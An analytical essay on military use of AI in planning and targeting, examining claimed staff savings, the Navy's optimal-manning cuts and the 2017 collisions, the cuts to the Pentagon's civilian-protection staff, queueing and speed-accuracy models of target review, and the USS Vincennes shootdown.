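Both case studies in *Beyond Targeting*, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, are forecasts. In the first, Maven has sped up artillery targeting so much that guns could run out of shells, while supply planners still coordinate by voice, email and chat. Maven could forecast ammunition demand from the target list it already has. If it also had data on stocks, trucks and roads, it could keep a draft ammunition order up to date and plan deliveries in minutes.

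Units' stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The Army is working on better digital reports, but until it has them, planning software would produce fast plans based on wrong numbers.

The second case study is the air tasking cycle. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day starts. Adding a target later can force changes to aircraft and schedules throughout the plan, usually more than people can work through in the time left. The delay repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Software could trace the changes and offer planners a choice of solutions. This might make decisions better as well as faster, since aircraft could go to the targets that matter most that day instead of those that mattered three days earlier.

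Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably choose the weapons and plan the tactics for each target, and would leave this to experienced people. Their view is more cautious than the official account of DASH-2, but Claude's choice of an infrared weapon suggests they have reason for caution.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base their expected savings on Maven's record in targeting and on the scheduling software of delivery firms, which have an easier job in one respect because no enemy is trying to stop their deliveries. They also warn that staff may check information less if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything".

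### What the exercises leave unmeasured

None of the published accounts of DASH or the brigade's exercise describes an opponent feeding false information to a headquarters, as a real enemy would try to do. An officer who helped run DASH-2 called its scenario "generic red versus blue". In DASH-3, the tools worked from data that people had already verified. The brigade's captains describe their setting as "benign" and connected, and warn that commercial tools may not work when an enemy is disrupting communications.

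Decision quality depends not only on whether a plan is workable but also on whether anyone asked if the target was real. If an enemy set up an inflatable missile launcher, software could pick a suitable aircraft, weapon and route in eight seconds, and an evaluator could fairly call the plan workable, but the strike would waste a bomb on a decoy.

The Air Force has since made its scenarios harder. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later DASH in which the rules of engagement changed during the battle, and quotes Ohlund on problems with "no perfect answer". The article gives no figures for speed or quality in that event, so it is unclear whether the advantage seen in DASH-3 persisted.

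The grading could also be stricter. The Air Force evaluated tools from its own programme, and its releases neither define "viable and tactically valid" nor mention blind grading. Blind grading would be feasible, since the assessors in a 2024 exercise on moving supplies and support units did not know which team had used AI, according to Breaking Defense.

Researchers also know little about how these tools affect their users. Laboratory studies have examined how people rely on AI, but Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the effect of generative AI on human thinking and decisions "unexplored" in the Army's planning events. The published results don't show how a smaller staff would cope, since neither the Air Force nor the brigade reports having tested one.

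In DASH-3, people took about 19 minutes and software took less than one. None of the accounts covers a crew that received the software's options in the first minute and had the other 18 to question them. The most useful comparison for decision tempo would be between that crew's plans and those of a crew that had to decide at once. It would show commanders how much plan quality they give up, if any, by using the saved time for more taskings.

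## How expected savings in staff become real cuts

A headquarters that plans faster can produce more, check more, or do the same work with fewer people. Commanders have good reasons to want fewer people, because trained officers are scarce and a large headquarters is easier to find and hit. The danger is that leaders cut posts because they expect software to save work, before anyone has established everything the people in those posts do.

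### Twenty people and two thousand

The figure most often cited for such savings comes from Probasco's 2024 report. She writes that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Many consider that earlier cell the most efficient in American military history.

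The two numbers may not be counts of the same thing. The 20 were members of one team, while the 2,000 could include anyone whose work reached the 2003 cell, such as analysts in other buildings. Probasco doesn't define performance, which could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or accuracy, and she cites no source for either number in the passage. Her team interviewed people from the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors, so the comparison probably came from an interviewee. She considered it inappropriate to publish details of how the corps uses Maven.

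Others soon repeated the comparison in simpler terms. In the month the report came out, Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* stated that the 2003 cell "used" more than 2,000 staffers. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, says the corps reached comparable efficiency "with only 20 soldiers instead of 2,000", and takes this as evidence that Maven can reduce the number of people complex missions need.

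The corps also had help from outside its 20-person cell. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in developing Maven for the exercises, and a contractor, ECS Federal, managed which companies joined and left. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. If each of the 21 companies had five people supporting the corps, the count would rise from 20 to 125, and the ratio would fall from 100 to 1 to 16 to 1. That would still be a large saving, and the count may overstate the outside support, since the same engineers can support many headquarters at once. But a general who wants a 20-person cell needs to know who else has to be available when the software goes wrong.

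The 2003 cell worked in a war, whereas the corps ran exercises that began with simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. The exercises suggest that software can take over much of the searching, retyping and passing along of requests. They cannot show whether 20 people could keep going for weeks against an enemy who hides and deceives, or would reject as many bad targets as the 2003 cell did.

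### The case for a smaller staff

Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) make a detailed case for smaller headquarters in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Napoleonic staff is their term for a staff divided into specialised sections, a structure that grew out of reforms in revolutionary France and that most armies still use. They consider it too slow and too large for a war in which AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, can do much of the routine work.

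One of their arguments is that large staffs are hard to coordinate. Headquarters have added specialists as war has spread to space and information networks, and each specialist has to work with the others. Jensen calls the result "a coordination nightmare" with diminishing returns. A staff of 10 has 45 possible pairs of people, and a staff of 50 has 1,225. If the staff is divided into sections, most of those pairs never have to talk, but each handover between sections takes time, and section chiefs have to leave things out when they summarise their section's work.

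Jensen and Strohmeyer's other main argument is that large headquarters are vulnerable. Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse an opponent's decision-making with cyber attacks, jamming and long-range missiles, and they warn that a staff that cannot disperse and re-form may not survive the first attack. This argument holds even if AI turns out to be mediocre at planning, because a headquarters has to survive to make decisions. However, they acknowledge that relying on AI gives China more to attack unless the networks are built to withstand attack.

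Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three designs. In the Networked Staff, each section keeps its function but shrinks to a small team that reviews the work of its own AI agent. In the Relational Staff, clusters of agents produce competing plans within seconds, and the commander chooses between them. In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of people works with a planning agent, while other agents correct its drafts as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change. Jensen and Strohmeyer point out that the Networked Staff could fail if the links between its agents break. The Relational Staff depends on a commander with enough experience to ask the right questions.

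Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff, but the evidence for it is thin. They gave three language models a collection of more than 200 texts on doctrine, military history and sociology, then had the models assess how each design would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. Officers discussed the results in three workshops, with an average of ten officers in each. Jensen and Strohmeyer call these results "only illustrative". Yet one of their key findings is that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations", which is a strong claim to base on language models' assessments of hypothetical headquarters.

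Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supported their study. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan platform they used to run it. These interests do not make the points about coordination and vulnerability wrong. Their first recommendation is also sensible. They propose several years of wargames in which competing staff designs face the same threats, with annual reports to Congress. A force that followed this advice would have evidence about smaller staffs before it cut any posts.

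They concede that a staff that uses agents could lose what it learns by planning, which many officers value more than the plan itself. They also want officers who are "ready to assume control when networks degrade". These officers would need to be able to do the agents' work themselves, but a smaller staff has fewer posts in which to learn it.

### Work that a cut can remove unseen

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they can take over well only if they have kept in practice. Bainbridge noticed that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, and that their successors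 will lack those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Automation also creates new work. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that people debating military AI focus on machines doing people's jobs (substitution) and neglect the other work that becomes more valuable as a result (complements). When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter and jam. Computers likewise created jobs in designing, repairing and teaching software. Lindsay expects "unmanageable administrative complexity" to be one of the unintended consequences of military automation.

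He takes an example from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas recalled that the military flew programmers by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A count of only the operators would have missed the people who kept those computers working.

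A staffing cut that looks reasonable can still go wrong. Suppose a planning cell has six officers who each work ten hours a day, or 60 hours in total. Their listed tasks take 30 hours, so their utilisation, the share of their working time taken up by tasks, is 50 per cent. Software then reduces the listed tasks to 20 hours. A manager cuts the cell to three officers, who have 30 hours between them and should still have a third of their time free.

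But the new software needs current data, so someone has to remove duplicate targets, replace old images and chase units for their stock reports. The officers used to do some of this while preparing their slides, so it never appeared on a list of tasks. If this work takes four hours a day, the three officers are busy for 24 of their 30 hours, and utilisation is 80 per cent.

Then an offensive begins. The listed tasks double to 40 hours a day, and the data work brings the total to 44. Six officers could do this with 16 hours to spare, but three are 14 hours short. The cut removed time that looked like waste on a quiet day but that the cell needed for a surge.

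The three officers will probably drop tasks they can skip without causing an immediate delay, such as a second check. If they work in shifts, only one of them may be on duty at night, with nobody else there to make that check. Neglected data also weakens the remaining checks, because two officers who look at the same old image can both make the same mistake.

Dissent is also easy to lose, because an officer whose job is to argue against the plan may produce nothing that a manager can count, and on many days the plan goes ahead anyway. In a cell of three, that officer also has to help write the plan they are supposed to criticise. Denzel's concern about the willingness to say no is partly a staffing problem, since people need time and some independence to object.

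The loss of training takes longest to appear. Junior officers learn to recognize a good order by drafting orders and having a senior officer correct them. The section chiefs at Fort Polk could catch the software's errors because they knew the work. If software writes the first drafts and the junior posts disappear, the headquarters may run well for years on the experience of its older officers, but it will have trouble replacing them.

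Habits may change sooner. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school that found that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results or using their own judgement. The finding is about behaviour while people have the tool, so it doesn't establish whether staff officers would also lose the ability to plan without it.

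Some posts do become unnecessary when software takes over the drafting, and keeping them would waste good officers. But the manager in the example could not tell from a list of tasks which posts those were. A wrong guess is also hard to reverse, because the headquarters would need years to replace an experienced planner.

Probasco's August 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, returned to the danger of assumed staff savings. According to CSET, it examines how the growing use of AI could affect military decisions and human judgement. The danger is plausible, but AI was not the stated reason for the best-documented cuts, which were to crews on Navy ships in the 2000s and to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff in 2025.

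### The Navy's smaller crews

In October 2001 the US Navy began an initiative called optimal manning, which aimed to run its ships with fewer sailors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pressed the Navy in 2003 to save on crews by using labour-saving technology, and criticised its reluctance to accept new ideas about crew size.

The Navy tried reducing crews on a cruiser and a destroyer, and named better use of technology as one way to do it. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010), the Navy combined several watch stations into one and removed the port and starboard lookouts under typical conditions at sea. In 2004 it extended the reductions to its other cruisers and destroyers.

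| Average enlisted sailors per ship | 2001 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers: required by the Navy's model | 383 | 301 | −21% |
| Cruisers: assigned | 342 | 291 | −15% |
| Destroyers: required by the Navy's model | 324 | 259 | −20% |
| Destroyers: assigned | 290 | 240 | −17% |

The Navy achieved part of the reduction by studying the work and part by changing its staffing formula. In 2002 it raised the standard working week in its staffing model from 67 hours to 70. A ship with 20,100 hours of work a week needs 300 sailors at 67 hours each but only about 287 at 70, although the amount of work is the same. The Navy also cut the model's allowances for tasks such as getting out tools and putting them away. Officials told GAO that they changed the standards to bring the requirement down to the number of posts the Navy had authorised. They argued that ships had always managed with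 fewer sailors than the model required.

The changes made the ships look better staffed. An average cruiser had 89 per cent of its required enlisted sailors in 2001 and 97 per cent in 2009, even though it had 51 fewer people.

The model counted only work at sea, because the Navy had long assumed that ships had less to do in port. Sailors on 11 ships told GAO that work in port was growing. They had to guard against terrorist attacks and do more maintenance themselves because repair centres on shore had shrunk. Meanwhile, many of their shipmates were away on leave or at training courses.

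Training suffered because the Navy cut both instruction and crew sizes. In 2003 it replaced a six-month course for new officers with computer discs to study aboard ship, a change that officials said saved about $50 million a year. Ships' leaders told GAO that the new arrivals needed more teaching on the job and that the smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. The Navy had measured the savings in time and money but had no good measure of how well the trainees did their jobs.

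None of this showed up clearly in the safety record, so a leader who looked only at mishaps would have had little reason to stop the cuts. GAO found no definite trend in serious mishaps between 2001 and 2009. Inspectors judged three ships unfit for sustained combat in each of 2008 and 2009, compared with only one in the previous five years, but GAO considered these numbers too small to show a trend. Crews also told GAO that they now needed outside help to prepare for inspections, which could have hidden some of the decline.

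The Navy concluded in 2010 that optimal manning had harmed readiness, and it began to restore crews. By then maintenance backlogs were growing. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel, although it could not separate the effect of smaller crews from that of longer deployments and other causes. John Pendleton of GAO said in a podcast that the Navy cut crews to save money, but "it just didn't work out that way". According to GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017), a Navy study had found sailors working as much as 20 hours a week more than they were supposed to.

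GAO published its 2017 audit in May. The destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a commercial vessel off Japan in June, and the USS John S. McCain collided with another near Singapore in August. Seventeen sailors died in the two collisions. *U.S. Navy orders back to basics reforms after deadly collisions* (Stewart, 2017) reported that a Navy review found sailors under-trained and over-worked. A second official review concluded that the Navy had let its standards for training, maintenance and staffing erode until they were "nearly ineffective", especially for ships based in Japan, according to Defense Daily. The Navy's summary of that review describes a long departure from accepted standards that had come to seem normal.

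Investigators found that sailors borrowed from other ships were steering the McCain without training on its steering system (Navy Times, *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet*, 2021). The Fitzgerald had no chief quartermaster, a senior navigation specialist, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. GAO later concluded that crewing shortfalls had contributed to the collisions (Marine Log, *GAO to Navy*).

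Optimal manning is at most a partial explanation for the collisions. The initiative had ended in 2012, and the reviews also blamed training, fatigue and the way the Navy ran its ships in Japan. However, the flawed staffing model was still in use in 2017. The Navy corrected it only after the collisions, and the new calculation added 32 people to the required crew of a destroyer.

The Navy has been much slower to rebuild crews than it was to cut them. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that the Navy still routinely gave ships fewer people than its own studies called for, and that only 14 per cent of officers got adequate sleep. A later GAO audit found the fleet short of nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors, according to Defense News' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea*.

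The Navy's stated reasons were cost and efficiency, and the technology was ordinary automation, not AI. Its experience still shows what can happen when managers count only some of the work and assume staff will have time for the rest.

### The civilian-protection staff

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths in its operations. It later hired specialists to carry out the plan at the major commands and at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. These specialists studied who lived near possible targets, investigated reports of harm and trained others to do the same. Some worked as a red team, whose job is to challenge plans, and argued against particular strikes. The specialists did much of the checking and challenging that a targeting staff under pressure is likely to neglect.

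Most of them left or lost their posts in 2025. Published counts differ, largely because they cover different groups. The whole programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The Center alone fell from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

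The same official report describes the cut from 40 staff to nine as a reduction of about two thirds, but it is 78 per cent. A Military.com article, *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), puts the Center's earlier staff at roughly 30. The figure of 40 includes contractors. If there were about ten of them and the other counts left them out, the cut would be from 30 to nine, or 70 per cent, which is close to the reported two thirds.

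The counts for Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, are harder to reconcile. Defense One reports that the command had a staff of 16 and said it needed at least nine. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports a team of ten and cites Admiral Cooper for the reduction. Both outlets report that one person was left. The starting figures may differ because one counts posts and the other counts the people in them, but neither outlet explains the difference.

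The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing parts of the programme. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision. Even so, the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025 and for instructors for red-team training. The steering committee stopped meeting. One command had largely given up its specialists by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

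Officials began to dismantle the programme because they expected a cut. The June 2025 budget request then included cuts to its funding and posts. Staff could shrink in the same way with AI, without any leader deciding that they should, if managers leave posts empty or stop training people because they expect software to do the work.

The DoD Inspector General blames the proposals only in part. Slow hiring and weak guidance from the steering committee had already delayed the plan, so some of the missing capacity had never existed. Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, called this account a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

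Whether the department is complying with the law is also in dispute. The inspector general concluded that it "may not comply" with the civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that the law was already being broken.

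Military commanders had warned against the cuts. Early in 2025, Hegseth let them choose between keeping the programme with 65 per cent fewer staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing it. Nine chose the reduced programme, and two asked to keep the full one, according to Defense One. Central Command pressed to keep all its staff and warned of an "increased risk of target misidentification and reduced battlespace awareness". Joint Staff and command officials later told the inspector general that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from their usual duties. These objections concerned military effectiveness as well as civilian lives, though commanders tend to defend their own staffs. Democratic senators have since asked whether the cuts contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

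AI was not a stated reason for these cuts. Officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The Army secretary called the programme redundant, an Army official spoke of streamlining, and the Department of War's report refers to a realignment of priorities. Hunke, of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, connects the threat to the programme with wider reductions in the federal workforce.

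AI tools arrived while the staff was shrinking. The Center added a layer of information about civilians to Maven, and one defence official told The Intercept that this gave civilians better protection. The Center also built a prototype AI assistant. According to the Department of War, the assistant cut the time the civil affairs staff needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an exercise with the XVIII Airborne Corps.

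That figure covers one task in one exercise, and the department published no accuracy figure alongside it. Validating data about a neighbourhood is also only part of the specialists' work, which included interviewing people harmed by American strikes and objecting to proposed ones. The assistant relied on knowledge that the Center's staff had put together, and someone has to keep that knowledge current. A manager could still easily read the figure as a reason not to rehire anyone.

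In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. That is 35 per cent of its former size, the same share that the least severe of Hegseth's three options would have kept a year earlier. Hiring them may take time. Officials from 14 parts of the department told the inspector general that they had struggled to find and train qualified people the first time.

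## What less time per decision does to accuracy

When software finds more targets and a headquarters has fewer people to review them, the time for each review can fall quickly. How much accuracy falls depends on what reviewers used the lost time for, how clear the evidence is and how much experience they have with similar cases.

### Minutes per target

A hypothetical headquarters keeps 20 reviewers on duty round the clock, which requires at least 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer spends 75 per cent of a shift on reviews and the rest on briefings, handovers and breaks, so the headquarters has 20 × 24 × 0.75 = 360 hours of review time a day. If 1,000 targets arrive each day, reviewers have an average of 21.6 minutes for each one.

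If the software doubles the number of targets, the time for each one halves to 10.8 minutes. If the headquarters also halves the number of reviewers because it expected the software to save work, the time falls to 5.4 minutes, a quarter of the original.

The loss of scrutiny may be larger than the cut in total time per target. Opening the file, reading the summary and recording the decision might take three minutes per target, however many targets there are. The time left for examining the evidence would then fall from 18.6 minutes to 2.4, a cut of 87 per cent. But the loss could also be close to zero. If reviewers used to spend 16 of their 21.6 minutes looking for images that the software now supplies, they had 5.6 minutes for judgement before and have 5.4 now. A manager can't tell which is true from the number of targets and reviewers alone.

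### Queues and deadlines

Another problem is that targets arrive in bunches, which these averages don't show. In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, if cases arrive at an average rate of λ an hour and a team that handles one case at a time can clear μ an hour, the average case takes 1/(μ − λ) hours from arrival to decision. This formula applies only when arrivals and review times both vary at random in a particular way and λ is smaller than μ. If λ is not smaller than μ, the queue keeps growing.

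A team that can clear 10 cases an hour takes an average of six minutes to review each one. If 8 cases arrive an hour, the average case takes 30 minutes, including 24 minutes of waiting. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two hours, so a 19 per cent rise in arrivals quadruples the total time. The team is now busy 95 per cent of the time, up from 80 per cent. It still has some free time, but only when no case is waiting, and it cannot save that time for the next rush.

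Few commanders would accept a two-hour delay for a target that may soon move, so reviewers shorten their checks instead. To bring the average delay back to 30 minutes when 9.5 cases arrive an hour, the team has to be able to clear 11.5 an hour, which leaves 5.2 minutes for each review. With 12 arrivals an hour, it has to be able to clear 14, at 4.3 minutes each. This can happen without anyone ordering a lower standard, and a display of average elapsed time would stay at 30 minutes as the reviews got shorter.

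### How busy an operator can be

Researchers who study drone operators use similar ideas. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* explains that an operator's job has shifted from steering one vehicle to handling a flow of tasks from several.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) discusses a formula for how many vehicles one person can control. The limit is NT/IT + 1, where NT (neglect time) is how long a vehicle can safely go without attention and IT (interaction time) is how long the operator must then spend on it. If a drone can fly alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can control five.

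An operator with five such drones would be busy 100 per cent of the time. That works only if the drones need help one at a time. If two need it at once, one has to wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up.

The queueing formula also treats a review at 95 per cent utilisation as just as good as one at 50 per cent. Donmez, Nehme and Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated vehicles, dropped this kind of assumption in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. In their simulation, the operator's attention depends on utilisation, so workload affects how well the whole system performs. In such a model, a busy operator can be slow to notice that a vehicle needs help, which adds to the wait in the queue.

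In an experiment with simulated drones, long periods with little to do did not necessarily harm operators' performance. Operators with different amounts of work also tended to end up about equally busy, so a manager who measures only how busy people are may overestimate or underestimate how much work the job requires. Drone operators and target reviewers do different tasks, so a headquarters could not simply apply a safe workload limit for one to the other.

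### The drift-diffusion model

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and they most often explain it with the drift-diffusion model.

Imagine an analyst who has to decide whether a blurred shape is a truck or a missile launcher. Each glance adds a little evidence, some of it misleading. In the model, a running total of evidence starts at zero. It drifts towards the right answer at an average rate *v*, while random noise of size *s* pushes it up and down. The analyst decides when the total reaches a threshold, +*a* for the right answer or −*a* for the wrong one. The threshold is how much evidence the analyst demands before deciding. Two formulas follow:

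Error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*va*/*s*²))

Mean time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*/*s*²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. If *v* and *s* are both 1, changing the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Mean time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.99 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 11.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 26.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts the time per decision by about 60 per cent, but the analyst would make about 119 mistakes per 1,000 decisions instead of 18. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 adds roughly one unit of time per decision and prevents only about 15 mistakes per 1,000, because few are left to prevent. The time units are arbitrary, so these figures are not forecasts for real reviewers.

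Software can improve both speed and accuracy if it improves the evidence. If clearer images doubled *v*, an analyst with a threshold of 1 would be wrong 1.8 per cent of the time and take 0.48 units, matching the slow analyst's accuracy in a quarter of the time. The effect of machine advice is less predictable because people rely on it more when they have had little time to examine the evidence themselves, according to *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medicine.

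Accuracy also depends on who decides when to stop. The analyst in the table stops once the evidence is strong enough, and so spends less time on clear cases than on unclear ones. If a superior fixed the time at 1.93 units for every case, the average time would be the same, but the error rate would rise from 1.8 to 8.2 per cent, because the analyst would spend time on cases that were already clear and run out of time on the others.

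However, extra time is not always worth taking. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* considers people who want to make as many correct decisions as they can in a fixed period. They should decide quickly when the signal is very clear, and also when there is no signal, because they would learn nothing by waiting. Taking longer is worthwhile when the signal is between these extremes. An analyst whose image is too blurred to interpret would therefore benefit more from another image than from a few more minutes with the same one.

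### Where the simple model stops applying

The trade-off between speed and accuracy is well established. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* notes that researchers have found it in people, monkeys, rodents and insects, for nearly every kind of decision. The same paper describes effects of hurrying that the diffusion model cannot explain if hurrying changes only the threshold, the amount of evidence needed to make a decision.

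The evidence also comes mostly from very short tasks. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* reports that people who took longer to decide were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57, but the average response took 2.27 seconds. Researchers typically apply the model to very fast choices between two options, according to *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information*. A target review takes minutes, and the reviewer can ask a colleague, order a new image or postpone the decision.

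Professional chess is closer to a staff officer's work, because the problems are hard and the players care about the result. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) examined more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 games and found that faster moves were better.

The chess result is compatible with the trade-off because the players chose how long to think. A player who sees a good move plays it, and one who is still thinking after ten minutes is often stuck. The diffusion model produces the same pattern when some cases are harder than others, since the hard ones take longest and cause most of the errors. The chess result is a good reason not to treat every quick decision as careless, but it doesn't show that players would do better if they were given less time.

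Experts can also decide quickly because they recognise the situation. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of firefighting commanders by Gary Klein and colleagues in the 1980s. The researchers expected the commanders to compare two options, but most considered only one. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a response that usually worked, and pictured the crew carrying it out. The crew went ahead if the response looked sound; otherwise the commander adjusted it or considered another. Nurses in intensive care for newborns could similarly spot dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, although at first they could not explain how.

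Daniel Kahneman had the opposite experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli military. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable enough to contain patterns and the person has had a real chance to learn them, and that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

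Military jobs differ in how much feedback people get on their decisions. A gunner who sees where each shell lands gets quick, clear feedback and can become very good at fast corrections. An analyst who labels buildings may never find out who was inside. After a thousand such decisions, the analyst will be faster and more confident but not necessarily more accurate. Quick decisions by experienced people are therefore safest in units that later learn whether their decisions were right.

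### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, one of the Navy's most advanced combat systems, and its radar tracked the airliner correctly the whole time. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the decision almost second by second from the ship's data tapes.

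The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military aircraft shared. An operator checking the aircraft's identity saw a radio code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had left his equipment reading signals from around the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, but the report of an F-14 spread through the control room and most of the crew believed it.

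Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Meanwhile, he was directing the gun battle, with one gun jammed and the ship turning so hard that equipment fell over. An officer told him the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because his ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft.

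About 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, wrote that the ship's senior air-warfare officer passed the report to Rogers without looking at the read-out in front of him, which would have shown the error at once. The air-warfare officer testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

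Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and put a less experienced officer in charge of coordinating air defence. Crist thought the change was a sound decision that Rogers could not have expected to backfire, but concluded that it "in effect denied a double check" on the reports.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at the airliner's true height could still have attacked and Rogers had other reasons to fear it. Both considered his decision reasonable given what his crew had told him. Fogarty added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system.

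Lack of time made all of this worse, but it does not fully explain the mistake. The drift-diffusion model assumes that each new piece of evidence is independent, and much of the evidence on the Vincennes was not. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not establish that any of them had reached that view on their own. A two-second look at the altitude read-out could have helped more than another minute of similar reports, which would probably have made the crew more certain of a wrong answer.

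A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Two of its crew recalled identifying the aircraft as a civilian flight, and its captain judged it no threat to his ship. His decision was easier, since the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gun battle.

Waiting could also have been fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, with missiles after the ship's commander decided not to fire. According to the Department of Defense, that attack helped influence Rogers. A crew that demands more evidence before firing will shoot down fewer airliners, but it will also take longer to respond to a real attack.

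### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Two medical specialists who advised the investigation thought stress had led crew members to distort what they saw without realising it. They called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who are sure what is happening unconsciously make the evidence fit. Fogarty recommended further research on stress, and the Navy started the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme.

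*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes errors that experienced officers made in simulated missions near a coast. When time was short and the information was ambiguous, officers mixed up aircraft with similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending, the same mistake the Vincennes crew had made. Some kept their first assessment of an aircraft throughout the exercise, whatever they learned later.

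The officers mostly decided by recognition, as Klein's fire commanders did. Matching events to past experience accounted for 87 per cent of the information they exchanged or used to assess the situation. In 94 per cent of cases, they chose an action by recognising which standard tactic applied. These figures don't measure how often the officers were right. On a crowded coast, where an airliner and a fighter can look alike on a screen, an officer can easily match an aircraft to the wrong pattern.

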